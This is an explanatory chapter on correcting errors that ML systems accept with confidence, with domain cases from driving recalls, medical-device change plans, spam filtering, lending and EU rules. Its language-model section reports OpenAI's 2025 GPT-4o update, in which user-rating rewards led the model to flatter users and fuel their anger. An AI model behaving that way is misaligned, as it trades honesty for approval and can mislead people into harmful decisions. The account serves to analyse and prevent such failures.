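The results of Hu and colleagues also suggest that OOD examples are not always harmful. When all their new data were OOD, adding a tenth of that data to the old examples raised accuracy on similar inputs by 26 points and left accuracy on the original test set unchanged. OOD examples can therefore improve accuracy on similar inputs, provided that their labels are correct and the old data stay in the training set. Inputs from unknown classes can't be labelled correctly unless the team adds a class for them.

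### Choosing which inputs to label

A team that can label only a few hundred inputs has to choose which ones. Hu and colleagues compared six selection methods and found that the best one depended on the share of new images that were OOD. When all of them were OOD, random selection gave the highest accuracy in 90 of 192 comparisons, and the runner-up did so in 47. When 10% were OOD, random selection came first in only seven, and the best methods were those that picked the inputs on which the network was least certain.

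Their own method, DAT, combines the two approaches by using an OOD detector to divide the new inputs into in-distribution and OOD. DAT takes the in-distribution inputs with the most uncertain predictions. It also draws many random samples of the OOD inputs and keeps the sample whose mix of predicted classes best matches that of the test data.

DAT came first in an average of 61 of 192 comparisons, against 26 for the next-best method. But with 10% OOD images, it came first in 38 and one of the uncertainty measures came first in 63. On data with natural changes, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras, DAT beat random selection by an average of 1.6 points. Hu and colleagues had trained the detector on OOD examples of the same kind, including 20,000 photographs from the new cameras, and an operator will seldom have such a collection in advance.

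Choosing uncertain predictions is also a poor way to find accepted errors. A common measure of uncertainty is the Gini score,

$$1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. For the two photographs in the first worked example, with top scores of 0.94 and 0.67, it is about 0.11 and 0.49. The method would send the second photograph to a reviewer, but a softmax detector with a threshold of 0.9 has already rejected that one. A confident error resembles the first photograph and stays near the bottom of the list.

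Variety is another criterion, because labeling many errors with a common cause is redundant. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, look for a set of inputs with high Gini scores that also differ from one another. Their method describes each image by a list of numbers and measures the variety of a set by

$$\det(F F^{\mathsf T})$$

where each row of F describes one image. With two numbers per image, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a value of 1, while the rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give only 0.01, because the second pair is nearly identical. Adding the inputs that DeepGD chose to the training data improved networks more than adding those from the nine methods that Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared it with.

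Selecting for variety seems to work well only with a fairly large sample. In the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, one method that maximizes variety had the lowest average gain of all the methods with 50 labels (0.9 points) and the highest with 200 (4.8 points).

Errors that people find by trying to fool a network are not a representative sample, so they need particular care. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) offer related evidence in *Robust Active Learning*. They trained networks on images that a program had altered to fool the network, and compared 11 ways of selecting which images to use. None produced networks that resisted attacks better than random selection did, and some did much worse, even though several improved accuracy on ordinary images.

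They attribute this to the selection methods' bias toward unusual inputs. Their alternative picks a set with the same spread of uncertainty as the whole collection, and it beat random selection by up to 3.84% in resisting attacks. A program, rather than human searchers, produced the altered images, so the result applies here only by analogy. It still supports keeping deliberately collected errors a minority of the training data and adding a representative sample alongside them.

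### New errors on inputs that used to be right

You et al. found that retraining can break correct predictions as well as fix wrong ones. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the number fixed and the number broken. A team can count both by running the old and new networks on the same labeled inputs.

| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old network right** | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
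| **Old network wrong** | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| **All** | **9,600** | **400** | **10,000** |

The error rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but half of the remaining errors are new. The same improvement could come from correcting 100 errors and introducing none, which most operators would prefer.

If accuracy drops after retraining, the size of the drop is the smallest possible share of test inputs that are new errors. When Hu and colleagues retrained on OOD data alone, accuracy on the original test set fell by 27.4 points. For every 1,000 test inputs, the retrained network therefore misclassified at least 274 that the old network had classified correctly. A rise in accuracy doesn't show whether there are new errors, so a team has to compare the two networks input by input.

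Chance can also produce a small difference between the number of corrections and the number of new errors. If retraining had no real effect on accuracy, each changed prediction would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. With 500 changes, the difference would typically be about √500, or 22, so 100 more corrections than new errors would be strong evidence of improvement. With 30 corrections and 20 new errors, the difference is 10, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7, so this is only weak evidence of improvement.

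New errors are most likely on inputs that resemble the added ones. For example, the sign reader mistakes old 50 km/h signs with heavy digits for 80 km/h signs. If the team adds 500 photographs of old signs, all with a limit of 50, the network may learn that heavy digits mean 50. It will then misread old 80 km/h signs that it used to read correctly. To prevent this, the team should also add old signs with other limits, even if nobody has reported an error on them.

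The team can also add a term to the loss that penalizes the new network for moving away from the old network's correct predictions. This makes new errors less likely but also makes the network slower to change where it should. The term must exclude the old network's wrong predictions, or training will preserve them.

### Keeping some errors for testing

If a team trains on every error it has found, it has none left to test whether the retraining worked, because the network may have memorized the examples it now classifies correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore excluded the retraining examples from the data on which they measured accuracy.

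Near-copies of an image must all go into the training set or all go into the test set. A camera may record the same sign in 30 successive frames. If 20 frames go into training and 10 into the test, the network can pass by recognizing that one sign. The team should divide the errors by sign, patient or recording, not by image.

Testing on only a few held-back errors gives an imprecise estimate of the retrained network's error rate. In the earlier investigation, reviewers found 28 errors on old signs. Suppose the team keeps 14 from different signs for testing and the retrained network reads all of them correctly. Its true error rate on such signs could still be as high as 19%, by the same calculation as for a random audit that finds no errors.

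Errors held out from training also cannot be the only test. The old network got all of them wrong, so almost any change looks like an improvement. The team needs at least two more test sets. One is a random sample of the inputs the system receives, which shows whether the overall error rate has fallen. The other is a set of inputs that resemble the errors but that the old network got right, because new errors are most likely there.

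If the team retrains repeatedly and always keeps the version that does best on the reserve, it gradually fits the network to the reserve as well. The team can avoid this by periodically moving old errors from the reserve into the training data and replacing them with newly found ones.

### Refitting the detector

Retraining changes the scores that the detector uses, so a network can become more accurate while the detector accepts more of its errors.

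| | Wrong predictions | Share accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| After retraining, same threshold | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| After retraining, higher threshold | 400 | 45% | 180 |

Here retraining made the network more confident in general, so more of its wrong predictions pass the old threshold. The team has to choose a new threshold using labeled inputs held out from training, then measure the accepted errors again.

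A detector that uses distances needs more work, because the training values it stores came from the old network. The team has to run the training examples through the new network and store the results. The stored results should include newly added examples only if the new network classifies them correctly, for the same reason that Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified training images.

If the team has added a new kind of input, such as night-time photographs, the refitted detector should accept them too. Otherwise it will keep rejecting them even though the network now classifies them correctly, and the operator will gain little from the retraining. A detector that is a separate model must also be trained on the new inputs, because changing the classifier's weights does not change the detector.

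A team can also retrain the detector without changing the main network. Stocco and Tonella (2021) did this in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* for a program that predicts failures of a self-driving car in a simulator. The predictor raises false alarms when normal driving conditions drift away from those it learned. Their method uses confidence measures from the car's operation to guide retraining and weights the new data by reconstruction error, which measures how badly a model rebuilds an image after compressing it.

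Stocco and Tonella report that retraining greatly reduced false alarms, while the predictor could still warn of failures up to several seconds ahead. But a predictor can raise fewer false alarms without accepting fewer errors. If data from the car's operation include unnoticed failures, a predictor retrained on that data as examples of normal driving may learn to accept similar failures. Before retraining, a team should check a random sample of the drives in which the predictor raised no alarm and remove any failures it finds.

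## How the right response depends on the application

Careful retraining, with fresh test sets and a refitted detector, can take weeks. That is too slow for a spam filter, and the maker of a medical device may need a regulator's permission before changing the network at all.

### The features that decide

Five facts about an application largely settle what to do with an accepted error:

- how much harm one error does;
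- how soon, and how surely, anyone learns the right answer;
- how fast the inputs change;
- whether a person can review a prediction before someone acts on it;
- whether the operator may lawfully change the model.

A short formula shows why the second of these matters so much. Suppose a system receives n inputs a day and a fault makes a share p of its predictions wrong. If people need t_d days to discover the fault and another t_r days to repair it, the number of errors in the meantime is

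$$E = n\,p\,(t_d + t_r)$$

Suppose a hospital discovers the tumors its scan-reading model missed after a year on average, when patients return with symptoms. If repair then takes 60 days, the fault lasts 425 days. Cutting the repair to 5 days prevents only 13% of the errors, whereas an audit that finds the fault within 30 days prevents 79%, so the hospital should spend its money on audits. Users of a spam filter may complain within an hour, while an update takes a day. Cutting the update to an hour then prevents 92% of the errors, so the mail provider should spend its money on faster updates.

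The features can also favor conflicting responses. Serious harm is a reason both to act at once and to test every change thoroughly. Operators can often do both by restricting the system's use immediately and changing the model later.

### Driving: seeing the bus and still passing it

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when every part of a vehicle works as designed but the design can't cope with some situation on the road. It sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. An accepted error that nobody foresaw belongs among the unknown hazardous situations. Once someone reports it, engineers can test for it and reduce the risk, so the standard also covers monitoring vehicles after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for the AI components of road vehicles, including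 the data they learn from. Under this approach, a hazardous situation needs treatment even if every component meets its specification, so it matters little whether anyone calls the error a bug.

A recall by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, shows why it is important to find the stage that failed. Some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing or a stop arm extended. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The events had three stages.

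1. The car slowed or stopped for the bus, so the software had detected something it should yield to.
2. The software then predicted what other road users intended to do, and wrongly concluded that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature meant to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles made it drive on.

Perception apparently worked, but the prediction was wrong, and the planning software then ranked clearing the way above waiting for the bus. Labeling more photographs of school buses and retraining an image classifier would probably have made no difference.

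The feature in the third stage already existed, but the behavior appeared only with a software release that changed the prediction method. So this was also a case of an update breaking something that used to work.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo issues the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| September 22 | Field monitoring records what Waymo later identifies as the first known case |
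| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events find the cause and write a correction |
| October 30 | A safety committee decides not to wait for the next regular release |
| November 5–17 | All 3,067 affected cars receive the correction |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

The last cars received the correction 56 days after the first known case. In *Investigation PE25013*, opened in October 2025, NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the cars drove roughly 16 million miles in those 56 days. NHTSA used the same weekly mileage to argue that the incident it was examining was probably not the first. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

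Waymo corrected the software before it decided on the recall. US vehicle law allows this order, so Waymo did not have to leave a known fault on the road while waiting for approval, but it also means that the regulator examines the remedy only afterwards. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November 2026, NHTSA is asking whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

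At least one of the later incidents happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On January 12, 2026, in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car then passed the bus, as did five human drivers.

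The system asked for help, so this was not an accepted error. The human oracle gave the wrong answer. If Waymo had stored that answer as a training label, retraining would have made similar mistakes more likely. A live reviewer has only seconds to decide and perhaps a poor view, so it is safer to keep the car waiting unless a second person confirms that it may go.

Another recall is harder to trace to a single stage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes these events to giving other freeway hazards too much priority, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. Labeled images could help with recognition but not with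 priorities, so the remedy addressed both. It also made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

Both times, Waymo restricted freeway driving before it had a software remedy. Waymo changed its operations on April 20, the same day a car encountered an impassable flooded road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Restrictions like these work before anyone knows the cause.

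They also remain available when a repair falls short. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that by November Waymo had to recall the software again over closed freeway lanes. California had barred its cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a fix.

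### Medical devices: permission before retraining

A missed tumor can be fatal, and the correct diagnosis may take months to emerge. The inputs usually change slowly, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. A radiologist can often check a scan before anyone acts on the result, but one who checks only the scans that the detector rejects will miss the wrong predictions it accepts.

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) compared a range of confidence scores on four biomedical tasks and under several kinds of distribution shift, and found that none reliably prevented silent failures. They concluded that developers need to understand what in the data causes these failures, and built a tool that displays the failures in clusters.

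Even a developer who understands the cause can't always retrain. In the United States, the maker of an authorized medical device generally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining on missed tumors is meant to make the device more effective, so it will often need a new authorization.

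Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers get permission for device changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

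The FDA's December 2024 edition illustrates the limits with a hypothetical patient monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the monitor detects, stays within a stated margin of the original. In one scenario, the retrained model meets this condition and the manufacturer can release it. In another, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan did not cover this use, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before offering it. The FDA can seize a device if its manufacturer departs from the plan.

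The FDA also lists questions that a plan should answer, and several concern accepted errors directly:

- What triggers retraining? The FDA's examples are a certain amount of new data, an observed drift, or a fixed schedule.
- How many clinicians determine the correct diagnosis, what are their qualifications, and what happens when the answer is unclear?
- Do the mistakes in the reference diagnoses tend to coincide with the device's own mistakes?
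- How will the manufacturer keep the test data away from the developers, especially if it uses the data more than once?
- How will it track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events?
- When will it return devices to an earlier version?

None of the FDA's example triggers is a single error, and there are statistical reasons for that. Suppose a device detects 90% of tumors and a team wants to measure the retrained version's sensitivity to within 3 percentage points. With 95% confidence, the number of patients with tumors that it needs is about

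$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

If one scanned patient in 100 has a tumor, checking a change prompted by a single scan requires collecting about 38,400 scans. Frequent retraining also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass the test by luck.

A slow model update must not delay care. The hospital should correct the patient's diagnosis at once and recheck earlier scans that resemble the misread one, neither of which requires changing the network.

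Duties to report harm have their own deadlines. US manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally allows 15 days for a serious incident and 10 for a death. A misread scan that a radiologist corrects in time may not have to be reported, so the manufacturer may never hear of it unless its plan includes collecting such cases.

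### Malware and spam: when attackers write the training data

One spam message that reaches an inbox does little harm, and users often recognize it at once. Malware is more dangerous and harder to recognize. Both change within hours because attackers are trying to get past the filter. Attackers can search for errors to exploit by sending themselves test messages until one arrives.

Speed therefore matters more than a complete diagnosis. Suppose a campaign sends messages at an even rate for six hours. A rule that blocks the campaign's links after 30 minutes stops 92% of the messages. Retraining that finishes the next morning stops none, although it may help against the next campaign. The operator should begin with the rule.

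Operators still have to retrain the model afterwards, because rules catch only what someone has already seen. They normally don't need a regulator's approval, so they can update the model as often as their own tests allow. But frequent retraining doesn't always improve the model, as the loss of accuracy in the Android tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues shows. Operators should test on files collected later than the training files, to keep near-copies of the same malware out of the test set.

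The operator also has to check who supplied the examples. Suppose 300 recipients report a message as spam, while an attacker uses 500 fake accounts to mark it as legitimate. A majority vote gives the wrong label, and retraining on it makes the filter let the spam campaign through. Counting only accounts with a record of accurate reports would make this attack harder, because the attacker's fake accounts would first need such a record.

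Correct labels do not fully protect a model from malicious training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker could make the SpamBayes filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. These messages are correctly labeled as spam, but the filter learns from them to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it starts to block legitimate mail.

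Wrongly blocking something can do more harm than wrongly allowing it. A malware filter that deletes an essential system file may disable every computer that receives the update. Operators should therefore test each version of the filter on a large collection of files known to be harmless, and release it to a small share of computers first.

### Language-model products: ratings as a weak oracle

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT writes text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Its training text covers so many subjects that nobody can usefully separate in-distribution requests from out-of-distribution ones. A request may also have many good answers, so a reviewer can't simply supply the correct label. Developers instead collect ratings and preferences, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

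OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

In one stage of OpenAI's training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

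A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up from 90%. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8 - 0.2w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

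The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one when w is below 0.4. At w = 0.3 it scores 0.74 against 0.69, and at w = 0.5 it scores 0.70 against 0.75. The flattering answer can score higher even if every rating is sincere and nobody means to reward flattery.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The results of its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval, as the new reward signal did, and so could not show that the model had become sycophantic.

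OpenAI recovered quickly. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which it could do because it still had that version and needed nobody's permission. The restoration took about 24 hours.

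In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is only a partial answer, since a person can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never disagrees. OpenAI went further in its second account, adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block releases over behavior problems even when the measured results look good.

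This behavior is easy to call a bug under the definitions that depend on a specification, because OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. No one needs to agree on a tolerable error rate first. Retraining on more user ratings would have made the sycophancy worse. Ratings are better used to find conversations worth reviewing. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a trained reviewer can then establish what. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, because users may be pleased with a confident falsehood.

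### Lending: the error nobody sees

A lender finds out that it wrongly approved a loan when the borrower defaults, usually months or years later, but it has no way to learn that it refused someone who would have repaid. Retraining on past loans doesn't help with these wrong refusals, because the training data contain no outcomes for the people the model refused.

Suppose a lender refuses 4,000 applicants a year. To learn how many would have repaid, it could approve a random 2%, or 80 people. If 52 repay and 28 default, the lender takes losses on 28 loans but can estimate that about 65% of the refused applicants would have repaid, give or take 10 points. That is roughly 2,600 people a year. The lender may still be right to refuse the group, because a default rate of 35% can make the loans unprofitable.

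Refused applicants can also help correct errors in the input data. US law entitles them to the specific main reasons for a refusal, so someone refused because of a debt they never had can ask the lender to correct the record. A loan officer can fix this case immediately, and retraining the model would be the wrong response.

### Monitoring and incident duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many medical devices that use AI. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them and within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include grave harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. A single wrong prediction without such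 consequences is not a serious incident, but it still belongs in the monitoring data.

The Act resembles the FDA's approach in one respect. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified as part of the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification. Other changes may require a new assessment.

These duties start on different dates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2, 2025. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of August 2, 2026 for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems, and August 2, 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A provider of a high-risk system should therefore take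 its date from the Act as amended. The reporting duties in the Medical Device Regulation apply regardless of these dates.

### The cases side by side

The speeds in the last column are rough, and they assume that the operator has kept an earlier version to return to.

| Case | First response | Who reviews the error | Permitted speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Restrict where or when the cars drive | Engineers with the full recording, who identify the stage that failed | Days to weeks; in the US, the company can correct the software before filing a recall |
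| Medical devices | Correct the diagnosis, recheck similar scans and report serious harm | Several qualified clinicians, using later test results where they exist | As the authorized plan allows; other significant changes wait for the regulator |
| Malware and spam | Block the file, sender or link with a temporary rule | Security analysts; user reports count only from trusted accounts | Minutes to hours for a rule, days for retraining; normally no outside approval |
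| Language-model products | Restore the previous version or change the system prompt | Trained reviewers and expert testers; user ratings only show where to look | Hours to a day for a rollback; a new version waits for tests of its behavior |
| Lending | Check the applicant's data and reconsider the decision | A loan officer; for approved loans, the repayment record | Immediate for one applicant; months or years for the model, because outcomes arrive late |
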